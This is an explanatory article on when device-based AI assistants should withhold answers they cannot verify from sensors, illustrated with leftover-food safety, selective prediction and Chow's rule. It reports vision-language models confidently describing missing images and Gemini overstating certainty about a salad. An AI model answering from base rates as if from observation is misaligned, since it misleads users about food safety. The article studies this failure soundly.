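# How AI assistants in devices should answer questions their sensors cannot verify

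## What a device can verify, and when it should withhold an answer

An embodied assistant is an AI system that answers questions through a physical device with sensors, such as a phone, a pair of glasses, an appliance, a home camera or a robot. People sometimes ask these devices about things around them that no sensor on the device recorded. The assistant can then guess, or it can abstain, which means declining to answer, ideally with the reason and a way to find out. Engineers have studied that choice since the 1950s, at first for pattern-recognition systems. It now arises in ordinary homes because vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, will produce a fluent reply to almost any question about a scene.

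Suppose someone asks a refrigerator's AI assistant whether last night's rice is safe to eat. The assistant's camera shows a container of white rice on the middle shelf, and its thermometer reads 4 °C, which is normal for a refrigerator. Neither the image nor the reading shows how long the rice sat on the stove before someone put it away, and bacteria that grew during that time may leave no trace that a camera or air thermometer can detect. To answer, the assistant would need to know what temperatures the rice has been at, and for how long. If it replies that the rice is safe because it has been at 4 °C, it is using a single current reading of the air temperature to make a claim about the rice's temperature all night.

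### When the observation settles the question

A device's observation is everything its sensors and stored records supply about the situation in question. A question is answerable if its true answer is the same in every state of the world that fits both the observation and general knowledge. In symbols, let o be the observation, W(o) the set of states that general knowledge allows and that would have produced o, and q(w) the true answer in state w. The question is answerable if q(w) is the same for every w in W(o).

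The rice question fails this test. The cook might have put the rice away within an hour or left it on the counter until breakfast. By lunchtime, the device would record the same picture and the same 4 °C in either case, but the right answer would differ. "Is the air in the refrigerator at about 4 °C now?" passes, because a warm refrigerator would not ordinarily produce that reading.

Answerability therefore depends on both the question and the observation. A probe inside the container, or a camera that stored a time-stamped image whenever the door opened, would shrink W(o) and might settle the question. Sometimes an observation can settle it in only one direction. Visible mould on the rice means the answer is "no", but a clean surface leaves the question open.

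A device can sometimes answer a question even when no sensor reports the quantity by name. *Flash-Fusion* (Patherya, Dhekne and Romero, 2025), which describes a system for questioning sensor data in plain language, gives the example of an electrocardiogram table that has no column for heart rate. Software can still find the heartbeats in the voltage trace and calculate beats per minute from the spacing between them. By contrast, software cannot calculate a person's location from accelerometer readings, although a program trained on those readings may well return one.

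Applied strictly, the definition would mean a device could answer almost nothing, since thermometers break and someone could tape a photograph over the lens. A designer has to exclude some states as too far-fetched, and how improbable a state must be to be excluded depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The designer should still consider the possibility that rice was left out overnight, because that is the ordinary mishap the person is asking about.

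### Four gaps between question and observation

Observations can fall short in different ways, and each needs a different remedy. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from embodied question answering, a research task in which an agent answers questions about a space from what it has already seen or by going to look.

A question may be about a past event that the device did not record. For example, a robot's camera may show a vase on a table when someone asks who put it there. The camera was not recording when someone put the vase there, so the robot can answer only with the help of another record or a witness.

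Information can also be present but hidden from a device's sensors. If a robot cannot open a closed box in the living room, a sharper camera will not help it learn what is inside, because someone has to open the box.

Other facts cannot be checked from where the device is. In the paper's opening example, an elderly user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet. The agent says it is dry without having been there, and the user may slip. A mobile robot could have gone to look.

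Some questions ask about quantities that no sensor on the device measures. An agent asked for the area of a bedroom may have the whole room in view but no measured length from which to calculate the area. Devices often use a proxy, which is a measured quantity used in place of the one asked about. The refrigerator's air temperature is a fairly good proxy for the temperature of the rice after the rice has been inside for some hours, but it is useless for estimating the rice's temperature before it went in.

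One question can fall into several gaps at once. Whether food left on the counter is still safe depends on how long it has been there, which is in the past, and on bacteria, which no sensor in the kitchen counts. Wu and colleagues categorize questions differently and include some that fail because of their wording, such as what is on "the white cabinet" in a room with several, or what the teddy bear on the bed is made of when the bed has no teddy bear. Better sensors would not make those questions answerable. When 50 volunteers wrote 500 questions about videos of indoor spaces, 32.4 per cent of the questions, counting every type, called for abstention.

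### Why a fluent answer comes anyway

A language model learns to continue text with likely words during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, and in ordinary text an answer tends to follow a question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives. No training text records how many hours one household's rice spent on the counter, so observation is the only possible source for that fact.

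Later training reduces such errors, but most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues cite the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

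Vision-language models also describe images they were never given, a behaviour that Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call a mirage. Their paper, *Mirage*, tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on visual questions from 20 categories with the images removed. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time, including invented licence plates and expiration dates. For most of them, the rate reached 90 to 100 per cent when the prompt included the extra instructions common in evaluations.

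These answers are hard to catch because they are often right. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images. The same team trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat human radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average on held-out questions. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model used the picture.

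What is common in training text can also differ from what is common in the world, so an ungrounded answer may not reflect the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across all cases of that kind. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans, skin photographs and heart traces that they had not supplied, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the diseases it named most often.

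Asadi and colleagues suggest detecting the problem by removing the image and checking whether the model's answers change. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares M(x, q), the response to question q with image x, with M(∅, q), the response to the same question with no image. It treats the result as a proxy, because a single response given with the image does not show what that response is based on. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds a harder case, in which the image is genuine and of the right kind but is not the one the question is about. A stock model answers in this case too. The paper's training method stopped the model from answering when the image was blank, but the model still answered for some wrong images and began to refuse some valid ones.

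A filter can also sit between the model and the user. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes one that measures how well the question matches the image and withholds the answer if the match is poor. The 14 models tested had mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0 per cent, and the filter alone reduced the rate to 7.5 per cent. It would do little for the refrigerator, because it sorts images into related, unrelated, and blank or noise. A photograph of the rice would count as related to a question about the rice even if it didn't contain the answer.

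### Answering some questions and withholding the rest

In selective prediction, a system answers some questions and withholds an answer on the rest. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, build such a system from two functions. The answering function f takes an input x, here an image with a question, and produces an answer. The selection function g takes the same input and returns 1 if the system should give the answer f(x) or 0 if it should abstain. In practice, g usually estimates the probability that f(x) is right, called the confidence, and compares it with a threshold.

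Two numbers describe how the pair performs on n questions. Coverage is the share of questions that the system chooses to answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

coverage = Σ g(xᵢ) / n

selective risk = Σ ℓᵢ · g(xᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose the kitchen assistant receives five questions in a day, with these invented figures, and suppose the rice did in fact stand out all night:

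| Question | Assistant's answer | Confidence | Outcome | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the thermometer read? | 4 °C | 0.99 | right | yes |
| Is last night's rice safe? | Yes | 0.97 | wrong | no |
| Is there milk in the door? | Yes | 0.96 | right | yes |
| What is the use-by date on the milk? | 12 May | 0.80 | right | yes |
| How many eggs are in the closed carton? | Six | 0.40 | wrong | no |

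If the assistant answers everything, coverage is 5/5 and selective risk is 2/5, or 40 per cent. A threshold of 0.5 removes the eggs, so coverage falls to 4/5 and selective risk to 1/4. Raising the threshold to 0.95 also removes the use-by date, which the assistant had read correctly, but keeps the rice. Coverage falls to 3/5 and selective risk rises to 1/3. A stricter threshold lowers the risk only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, and here the wrong answer about the rice has higher confidence than the correct use-by date. A selection function that accepted exactly the answerable questions would also have a coverage of 3/5, but with no errors.

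How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones varies greatly between tasks. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 that an image classifier could answer on 60 per cent of ImageNet photographs with the right label missing from its five best guesses only 2 per cent of the time. On questions about photographs, the best models that Whitehead and colleagues tested were over 70 per cent accurate, but they could answer fewer than 7.5 per cent of the questions when the researchers used the models' own probabilities as confidence and allowed an error rate of 1 per cent. A separately trained selection function, which used the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer to decide whether to respond, raised the share of questions answered in one case from 6.8 to 15.6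 per cent.

### Chow's rule

Where to set the threshold depends on what an error costs. Chow worked out the best rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, and it follows from a few lines of algebra. Give the system 1 for a right answer, −c for a wrong one and 0 for abstention, and let p be the probability that its answer is right. The expected score from answering is

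p · 1 − (1 − p) · c = p(1 + c) − c.

Abstention scores 0, so answering is better only if p(1 + c) > c, that is, if

p > c / (1 + c).

The threshold is 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.9 when c = 9. When c = 19, one wrong answer cancels out nineteen right ones, and the threshold is 0.95.

A designer who cannot say how bad an error is compared with abstaining can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The system answers if the expected loss for an input is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. If the loss equals the threshold, the system may need to choose at random, with a set probability of answering. This result assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a device can only estimate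 them.

Those estimates can be far off. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models in the prompt how much abstaining would be rewarded, with rewards equivalent to error penalties from 0 to 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The assistant also scores below zero on the five kitchen questions at c = 19. With the matching threshold of 0.95, it gets two answers right and one wrong, for an average of (2 − 19)/5 = −3.4.

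Scoring abstention as zero is also a choice. If abstaining has the value a, the threshold becomes (a + c)/(1 + c). A bare refusal that leaves a hungry person to guess may have a negative value, which lowers the threshold. A refusal with a useful next step ("When did the rice go into the refrigerator?") may have a positive value. If it is worth half as much as a right answer and c = 19, the threshold rises to 19.5/20 = 0.975, and the assistant would withhold its answer about the rice.

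A single c is also a simplification, because a false "safe" can make someone ill, while a false "unsafe" wastes a bowl of rice. Franc and colleagues' formulation allows a separate loss for each kind of mistake.

### A base rate is not a check

Suppose now that the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that 97 per cent of the answers it gives with 97 per cent confidence are right. It has 97 per cent confidence that the rice is safe. With c = 19, the expected score from answering is 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.40, so under Chow's rule the assistant should answer "yes, it is safe".

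Suppose an assistant checks a container of rice in each of a hundred kitchens and gets the same image and the same 4 °C reading every time. In 97 kitchens someone put the rice away promptly, and in three it stood out all night. If the assistant says "safe" with 97 per cent confidence in every kitchen, it is right 97 times, so its confidence is calibrated. But nothing it observed distinguishes the three kitchens from the rest. The 97 per cent describes how people in general store rice, so it is the same for every container. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model with no knowledge of a language can satisfy a weaker form of calibration by giving every text the same probability. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can also be calibrated over the year without using any information about that day's weather.

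Bayes' rule makes the difference exact:

odds after observing = odds before × P(observation | safe) / P(observation | unsafe)

The air thermometer is about equally likely to read 4 °C at lunchtime whether the rice went in promptly or stood out overnight, so the reading leaves the odds that the rice is safe at about 97 to 3, or 32 to 1. A check is an observation that would probably have come out differently if the answer were different. Suppose the container has a temperature logger that shows prompt cooling for 95 per cent of safe portions and, through occasional faults, for 1 per cent of unsafe ones. If it shows prompt cooling, the odds rise from 32 to 1 to about 3,000 to 1. If it does not, they fall to about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62 per cent, and the assistant should no longer say "safe" if a wrong answer could do serious harm.

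An assistant may well say that most rice kept in a refrigerator is fine, since the 97 per cent figure is real information and people eat leftovers on weaker grounds every day. Presenting the figure as a finding about this container is misleading, because a person who hears "it's safe" from a device with a thermometer will reasonably suppose that the answer is based on a temperature reading. The share of safe portions may also be well below 97 per cent for the rice people ask about, since they are more likely to ask about rice that worries them, perhaps because they remember leaving it out. The person asking often knows the fact that would settle the question, and the assistant could ask for it.

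Raising c does not solve this problem. Once c passes about 32, Chow's rule withholds the answer about the rice, but it also withholds "there is milk in the door", which has a probability of 0.96 and is based on a clear view of the milk. Because the rule uses only the size of a probability and not its source, a device needs a separate test of whether the observation bears on the question.

### Uncertainty that a better model would not remove

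The use-by date in the example has a confidence of 0.80 for a different reason. The carton faces the camera, and a person could easily read the date from the image. The observation settles the question, but the model is weak at reading small print. Kalai and colleagues similarly distinguish errors about arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, from errors caused by a poor model. Their example of a poor model is a language model counting the letters in a word, a task it is poorly suited to because it processes text in chunks larger than single letters.

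A device's doubt can come from its model or from gaps in what it observed. If someone who missed nothing in the same images and records would have no doubt, the doubt came from the model, and a larger model or better training may remove it. If that person would still be unsure, only another observation will help, such as looking inside the carton, checking the bathroom or asking the cook. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions are unanswerable "regardless of model size, search and reasoning capabilities".

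Most methods for estimating confidence do not separate these sources. Whitehead and colleagues tried to predict a model's own uncertainty, not the intrinsic difficulty of questions, though they found that some of the questions their models declined were ambiguous or unanswerable. They also found that an earlier selection method for text questions did not carry over to questions with no answer. A popular remedy, which Kalai and colleagues use in their experiment, is to have the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. That should help with the eggs, where the model may answer six once and eight the next time. It will probably miss the rice, because a model that relies on what is usual will answer "safe" both times. Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how a model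 can abstain when that set is too large. However, a strong base rate can keep the set down to a single answer.

The distinction also changes what the assistant can usefully say when it withholds an answer. For the use-by date, it can say that it cannot read the print reliably and show the user an enlarged image. For the rice, it can say that it has the refrigerator's current temperature but no record of the hours before the rice went in, then ask how long the rice was left out.

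## Leftovers and cooked meat: safety that depends on temperature history

On 9 August 2026, the technology writer Lance Ulanoff took a tub of shop-made chicken salad out of his refrigerator and could not decide whether to eat it. The tub was marked as made on 1 August. The salad still looked fine, but he could not tell from the smell whether it was good. He recounts in TechRadar's *I asked Gemini if my chicken salad was still good* that he opened Gemini Live, which lets a user talk to Google's AI model while the phone's camera is on. He pointed the camera at the open tub, gave the date and asked, "Do you think it's still good?"

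Gemini first said that its information was no substitute for professional medical advice. It then cited guidelines that chicken salad keeps for three to four days in a refrigerator, calculated that Ulanoff's was eight days old, and told him that it was "no longer safe to eat and should be discarded". He threw it out. His account does not mention Gemini asking how he had stored it.

The advice was good, but it was worded with more certainty than the evidence supported. The date shows that the salad is past the recommended storage time, but not that it would make anyone ill. The picture seems to have contributed nothing, since every fact in the reply came from the date or from general guidelines. The disclaimer did not help either, because it covered only medical advice in general and omitted the key limitation, that Gemini had no record of how warm the salad had been.

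That omission would have mattered more if Ulanoff had asked on 3 August. The same arithmetic would then have given two days, which is within the guideline, and a model that relied on the date alone would have called the salad fine. That answer might have been wrong if the tub had spent an afternoon in a hot car. A recent date alone is therefore not enough to accept food, although an old one is enough to reject it.

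### Why the temperature now does not reveal the temperature then

What matters is the food's temperature history, meaning the temperatures it has been at and for how long. Suppose that someone makes chicken salad at noon and divides it between two tubs. Each starts with 100 cells per gram of a bacterium that doubles every 30 minutes in a warm room. These are illustrative figures, and real bacteria often need some time before they start to multiply. After t hours in the warm, with a doubling time of d hours, the count is

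N = N₀ · 2^(t/d).

The first tub goes into the refrigerator at one o'clock, after two doublings, with 400 cells per gram. The second stays on the counter until six. The cells double 12 times in those six hours, so the tub goes in with 100 × 4,096, or about 410,000 cells per gram.

Both tubs then cool towards the refrigerator's 4 °C. If the temperature gap between the salad and the surrounding air halves every hour, a tub that goes in at 24 °C is within a tenth of a degree of 4 °C after eight hours. By breakfast a thermometer in either tub reads 4 °C, but the tubs still differ in bacterial count, because cold slows bacteria without killing them. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Chilling* notes that some species, such as *Listeria monocytogenes*, even keep growing slowly in the cold.

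A camera, like the thermometer, cannot show whether the food is safe. A typical bacterium has a volume of about a cubic micrometre, so 410,000 of them take up less than a millionth of the gram of salad they are in. Smell is also unreliable. The UK government's *Student guide to food safety and hygiene*, updated in July 2026, warns people that they cannot see, smell or taste the bacteria that cause food poisoning, and tells them never to trust a sniff test on food past its use-by date.

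### Why reheating does not repair the past

Someone unsure about leftovers may decide to heat them thoroughly, and an assistant may well suggest it. Heat does kill bacterial cells quickly. Microbiologists measure this with the D-value, the time at a given temperature that kills 90 per cent of the cells. For *Salmonella* in chicken, the *Review of Quantitative Microbial Risk Assessment in Poultry Meat* gives a D-value of about 6 seconds at 70 °C and 24 minutes at 55 °C. Five successive 90 per cent reductions would cut 410,000 cells per gram to about four, which would take half a minute at 70 °C but two hours at 55 °C.

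Some bacteria, however, release toxins into food as they grow, and those toxins can remain after the cells die. *Staphylococcus aureus*, which many people carry on their skin and in their noses, produces enterotoxins, proteins that cause vomiting. It usually has to reach around 100,000 cells per gram to make enough toxin to cause illness. The second tub passed that level during its last few hours on the counter. Heat kills bacteria by damaging the many proteins and membranes they need to live, but an enterotoxin works as long as it keeps its shape, and its compact, tightly held structure lets much of it stay active through boiling.

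Rice has a similar problem. Education Authority Northern Ireland explains that raw rice can contain spores of *Bacillus cereus*, dormant cells that survive cooking. The Food Standards Agency warns caterers that bacteria can start growing again from the spores if the rice cools too slowly. Some strains make a toxin called cereulide, a small ring of twelve linked units. Most proteins stop working when heat unfolds them, but cereulide has no large folded structure to lose, and the bonds that close its ring hold at temperatures well above boiling.

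A probe reading of 74 °C in the middle of reheated rice is good evidence about living cells but almost none about the toxin cereulide. An assistant with that reading could truthfully confirm that the rice is hot enough to serve, but not that it is safe, because the toxin may have formed the evening before.

### Official rules are rules about history

Food agencies deal with the missing information by limiting time and temperature in advance. Their main numbers for leftovers are these:

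| Source | Refrigerate within | Refrigerator temperature | Eat within |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA's *Leftovers and Food Safety* | 2 hours, or 1 hour if it is above 32 °C | 4 °C or below | 3 to 4 days |
| *Student guide to food safety and hygiene* and Food Standards Agency | 1 to 2 hours; rice ideally within 1 hour | 5 °C or below | 48 hours; rice within 24 hours |
| NC State Extension (2021) | as soon as the meal is over | 5 °C or below | 7 days |

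The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and NC State Extension, North Carolina State University's public advice service, both advise reheating leftovers to 165 °F (74 °C), while the British advice is to heat them until they are steaming throughout. The range in which bacteria grow fast, often called the danger zone, is 40 to 140 °F (4 to 60 °C) according to USDA and 8 to 63 °C according to Britain's Food Standards Agency.

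A refrigerator's sensor can check at most one column of this table, and only roughly. The other columns concern when the food was cooked and how long it was left standing. Checking compliance with rules for professional kitchens requires even more history. The Eastern Health Authority's *Cooling Foods*, which applies to food businesses in part of South Australia, requires cooked rice, stews and sauces to cool from 60 to 21 °C within two hours and from 21 to 5 °C within four more. A single later temperature reading cannot show whether a stew met that standard.

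The limits also differ. Ulanoff's eight-day-old salad exceeds all of them, so Gemini did not need to choose. A five-day-old salad would be within the NC State limit but exceed the other two. Each adviser has chosen a different safety margin, although the bacteria are the same in Raleigh and London. An assistant that calls such a salad "unsafe" is presenting one agency's margin as a fact about the salad. It would be more accurate to name the limit and say that the salad exceeds it.

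An assistant can often give a conditional answer when it cannot give a definite one. The Conversation's *How to make sure your leftovers are safe to eat* gives conditional advice for takeaway meals. If the food sat in a warm car or at room temperature for more than two hours, it may be a food poisoning risk. If someone refrigerated it within two hours and handled it little, it is safe to reheat within two days, to at least 74 °C. An assistant that has no information about the car journey can give both pieces of advice, and the person who drove home with the food can tell which applies.

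### Brown burgers and white chicken

Cooked meat raises the same problem over a shorter period. Whether a burger is safe depends on how hot its centre became and for how long. People commonly use its colour as a proxy, and an assistant looking through a phone or oven camera can do the same.

Until June 1997, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) advised people without a thermometer to cook ground beef patties until the centre and juices were no longer pink, according to its *Color of Cooked Ground Beef as It Relates to Doneness*. It then told them to use a thermometer and disregard the colour, because researchers had found patties turning brown well below 160 °F (71 °C), the temperature the USDA recommends for ground beef.

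The reason is myoglobin, the pigment that makes beef red. Heat turns it greyish brown, but so does oxygen over time. Meat that has browned in storage will look cooked before it is, and some patties look well done at only 131 °F (55 °C). Conversely, meat with low acidity or a lot of pigment, both typical of bulls, can stay pink above 160 °F. Even in ordinary patties, colour changes little in the temperature range that matters most. In one experiment that USDA cites, patties cooked to 150 °F (66 °C) looked the same as those cooked to 160 °F.

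Hunt, Killinger and Campbell (1999), in *Incidence of Premature Browning During Cooking in Ground Beef Purchased at Retail*, measured how often ground beef browns prematurely. They bought one-pound packages from two stores, twice a day for eight days, and made one patty from the outer layer of each package and one from the inside. They cooked the patties on a griddle to 131 °F, checking the centre with a fine temperature probe, then cut them open and scored the colour from 1 (very dark red to purple) to 5 (tan, with no pink). Thirty of the 64 patties, or 47 per cent, scored at least 4 and so counted as prematurely brown. The rate was 62.5 per cent for the outer layer of packages bought in the morning and 25 per cent for the inside of packages bought in the afternoon and kept overnight. A score of 4 means "slightly pink", so a cook who insisted on no pink would have been misled less often.

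Hunt and colleagues found that 47 per cent of undercooked patties looked brown. They did not measure how often a brown patty is undercooked or test the meat for pathogens, so their data do not support their conclusion that cooking a patty until it is brown leaves a nearly one-in-two chance of live pathogens. The 47 per cent can be used to estimate how strongly a brown centre indicates that a patty is fully cooked. Suppose that a patty is equally likely to have reached 131 °F or 160 °F, and that every patty at 160 °F looks brown. By Bayes' rule, seeing brown multiplies the odds in favour of 160 °F by 1/0.47, or about 2.1, which raises the probability from 50 to 68 per cent. The real gain is smaller because some fully cooked patties stay pink.

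In a USDA survey of ground beef bought around the country, more than 25 per cent of fresh patties turned brown before reaching a safe temperature, which is enough to rule out colour as a test of safety. *Consumer Practices and Risk Factors that Predispose to Premature Browning* (Ramanathan, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) drew on an online survey of 1,030 Americans, of whom 906 ate burgers. About 67 per cent judged a burger by looking at it, and 13.5 per cent used a thermometer. A vision-language model that learns from people's photographs and cooking advice is therefore likely to judge burgers by appearance too.

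Raw chicken is already pale, so cooks have even less colour change to judge by. For *Cooking chicken at home*, Langsrud, Sørheim and colleagues (2020) filmed and interviewed 75 households in France, Norway, Portugal, Romania and the UK as they cooked a chicken meal. Thirty-three of the cooks checked the colour inside the meat, and one used a thermometer. They also surveyed 3,969 households in the same countries, of which 49.6 per cent checked the inside colour and 6.8 per cent used a thermometer.

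They then tested the method in a laboratory kitchen, injecting chicken breasts with about two million cells of *Salmonella* or *Campylobacter* per gram and grilling them to core temperatures of up to 70 °C. Most of the colour change came before the core reached 55 °C. At 65 °C the meat was already white, but about 1 per cent of the *Salmonella* in the core was still alive. The juices were too pale for the team's colour meter to register. Texture was a slightly better visual sign, because the meat lost its gloss and became coarsely fibrous between 65 and 70 °C, but the researchers did not test whether cooks, let alone cameras, can judge this reliably.

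Core temperature is also a proxy for safety. When the core reached 70 °C, the team could no longer detect bacteria there, but some survived on the parts of the surface that had not touched the grill. A thermometer in the thickest part can therefore read 70 °C while the sides remain undercooked, and most of the bacteria in shop-bought fillets are on the surface.

The experiment was deliberately severe, with a *Salmonella* dose far above what most raw chicken carries and one strain that was unusually resistant to heat. The results show that a white centre gives no assurance when the meat is heavily contaminated, but they do not show that half of Europe's chicken dinners are dangerous. If a user asks about a photograph of a sliced chicken breast, an assistant can say that the meat looks white, that chicken turns white before it is hot enough, and that thermometer readings from several places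 would be more informative.

### When "throw it out" is right and "it's unsafe" is not

An assistant can recommend discarding food without knowing that anything is wrong with it. Suppose that a container of leftovers has a 3 per cent chance of making someone ill, that an illness would cost the equivalent of 200 (in money, misery and lost work), and that replacing the meal would cost 5. These figures are invented. The expected cost of eating it is

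0.03 × 200 = 6,

which is more than 5, so discarding is the better choice. It remains the better choice as long as the chance of illness is above 5/200, or 2.5 per cent. This is the reasoning of Chow's rule applied to an action instead of an answer.

The food is still 97 per cent likely to be harmless, so "This is unsafe" would be false for 97 of every 100 such containers. "I'd throw it out, because I can't tell how long it was warm and it's cheap to replace" would be sound advice for all of them. It also tells the person what information the assistant lacks. Someone who knows that the food went straight into the refrigerator can say so, and the assistant should then lower its 3 per cent estimate of the risk.

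The right choice depends on the eater as well as the food. Young children, elderly people and those with weakened immune systems are most likely to become seriously ill from undercooked ground beef, according to USDA. If the harm from an illness is valued at 1,000 instead of 200, discarding the food is better whenever the risk of illness is above 0.5 per cent. If the harm stays at 200 but the household is short of money and a replacement meal is worth 20, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. A device rarely has either number unless someone provides it.

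An assistant that advised discarding every container with an uncertain past would waste 97 good meals for every three bad ones discarded, and at these prices it would save only 1 per container on average. If the environmental cost of wasted food adds 2 to the price of a replacement, eating the food becomes the better choice on average. People may also stop paying attention to such advice. Ulanoff, who grew up in a house where money was tight and food rarely went to waste, says the storage guideline that Gemini gave him is one he often ignores.

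The objection is fair about the numbers, and anyone who values food more highly should use a higher figure in the calculation. But a wish to avoid waste is not evidence that the food is safe. The objection also assumes that the only options are to eat the food or discard it, when the assistant could first ask whether it had been left out. If the person remembers reliably, they would eat the 97 good portions and discard the three bad ones, for an average loss of 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 plus the trouble of answering. That is far below both 5 and 6. Gemini lost nothing by not asking Ulanoff, because the salad was eight days old and should have been discarded whatever the answer. If it had been two days old, asking whether it had been left out would have been more useful than the advice Gemini gave.

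A device can also save food by reminding people to freeze it in time. The *Student guide* recommends freezing food no later than its use-by date, and dividing leftovers into portions labelled with the date. It also distinguishes use-by dates, which concern safety, from best-before dates, which concern quality and for which a sniff test is fine. A reminder on the second evening to freeze the rest of a stew avoids both illness and waste, and the device needs only a record of when the stew went into the fridge.

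### Instruments that could supply the missing history

The refrigerator's temperature log is the record most likely to exist already. It shows whether the appliance stayed cold, for instance through a power cut. But, as with last night's rice, it records only the air temperature, and it is relevant to the food only from the time the container went in. USDA warns that a big pot of soup takes a long time to cool. Its centre can stay in the danger zone for hours while the air around it is at 4 °C. The air reading may also be wrong, since the Food Standards Agency cautions that the dial on a refrigerator does not always show the right temperature and recommends a separate thermometer inside.

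A probe thermometer measures the temperature of the food itself, at one point and one moment. It is the right instrument at the end of cooking, when the cook needs to know the current temperature. The next day it can only show that the leftovers are cold. Thermometers also vary in quality. Langsrud and colleagues tested eight that cost from 5 to 200 euros. The cheapest read 64.3 °C in a water bath at 70 °C and took about 30 seconds to settle, a long time to hold a probe in a hot pan when checking several spots.

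Left in the food from the stove onwards, a probe that stores its readings becomes a data logger, and it comes closest to supplying what the assistant lacks. Software can turn its record into an estimate of growth. If the logger takes a reading Tᵢ at regular intervals of Δt, and d(T) is the doubling time of a given bacterium at temperature T, then

number of doublings = Σ Δt / d(Tᵢ).

Suppose a stew spends two hours at temperatures where the bacterium doubles every 30 minutes, then two hours at cooler temperatures where it doubles every two hours, and then stays cold. The bacterium doubles 4 + 1 = 5 times, a 32-fold increase. A temperature logger still doesn't identify the bacteria in the stew or measure how many there were at the start, and it records the temperature only where the probe sits. Its record can show that the stew met the cooling rules, but not that the stew is harmless.

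A time-temperature indicator, a cheaper device of the same kind, is a label containing a substance that changes colour irreversibly, and faster when warm. Its colour therefore reflects how warm it has been, and for how long, since someone activated it. A camera could read it easily. However, warmth may speed up this colour change more or less than it speeds up bacterial growth in a particular food. The label also usually sits on the outside of the package, which warms and cools sooner than the middle. The final colour can be the same after a short spell in a hot car as after a longer one in a cool kitchen.

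Other household records can help estimate the longest time a dish could have been left out. If the oven switched off at 19:10 and a camera in the refrigerator first showed the dish at 19:50, the dish stood out for at most 40 minutes before it went in. That inference fails if the camera misidentified the dish, or if someone later took it out again without the camera recording it.

The user's memory covers the hours food spent on the counter, which most devices do not record. It is free and, for most leftovers, the only record, but it is imprecise. If bacteria double every 30 minutes, someone who remembers three hours as two underestimates their number by a factor of four. The person asking may also not be the person who cooked, and a buyer like Ulanoff cannot know how long a salad stood in the shop before it reached the chilled counter.

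Electronic noses instead look for chemical traces present at the time of testing. Richman (2026), in *High-Tech 'E-Nose' Could Completely Change How We Determine Food Safety*, describes one from the University of California, Berkeley, where a team led by Carla Bassil put 16 small gas sensors on a chip. They trained software to recognize the signals from foods such as raw chicken and milk, both fresh and after several days out of the refrigerator. The device identifies spoilage and allergens with 92.6 per cent accuracy. The team has not yet tested its sensitivity on foods that give off more than one gas, and it is unclear whether it would work inside a refrigerator full of other smells.

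Even better sensors may not be able to establish that food is safe, because the microbes that make food smell bad are often not the ones that make people ill. Rice can contain the toxin cereulide without smelling unusual. An electronic nose could give an assistant good reason to say that milk has gone off, but the assistant could not tell from a "fresh" reading whether rice had been left out overnight.

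### What chatbot tests have measured so far

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems answer questions about food poisoning, but not yet questions like Ulanoff's. Demirsoy and Dikici (2026), in *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions*, put the 15 most common Google searches on the subject to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), DeepSeek, Mistral and Google's search engine with its AI-written summaries. Two experts rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. On DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging health information that is scored out of 80, DeepSeek scored 74 and 75, ChatGPT 62 and 61, and Google 30 and 34. Google's text was the easiest to read, at about a ninth-grade level by one standard formula, but US health bodies recommend a sixth-grade level for patients.

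These scores measure whether an answer is clear, balanced and complete. Demirsoy and Dikici point out that neither of their rating scales measures medical accuracy. The questions were also general, such as what the symptoms of food poisoning are, so a model can answer them from its training text without any sensor. A system could score full marks on all 15 questions and still tell someone that last night's rice is safe because the refrigerator is at 4 °C.

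A test of that failure would need cases that differ only in what the user says about storage. Researchers could show a model the same photograph of a container of food three times, with the user saying that the food was refrigerated within an hour, that it stood out all night, or nothing about storage. A model that relies on the picture or on what usually happens would give much the same verdict each time. A better model would accept the food in the first case, reject it in the second, and ask how long it had been out in the third.

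## Hidden ingredients and toxins: judging a meal or a mushroom from a photograph

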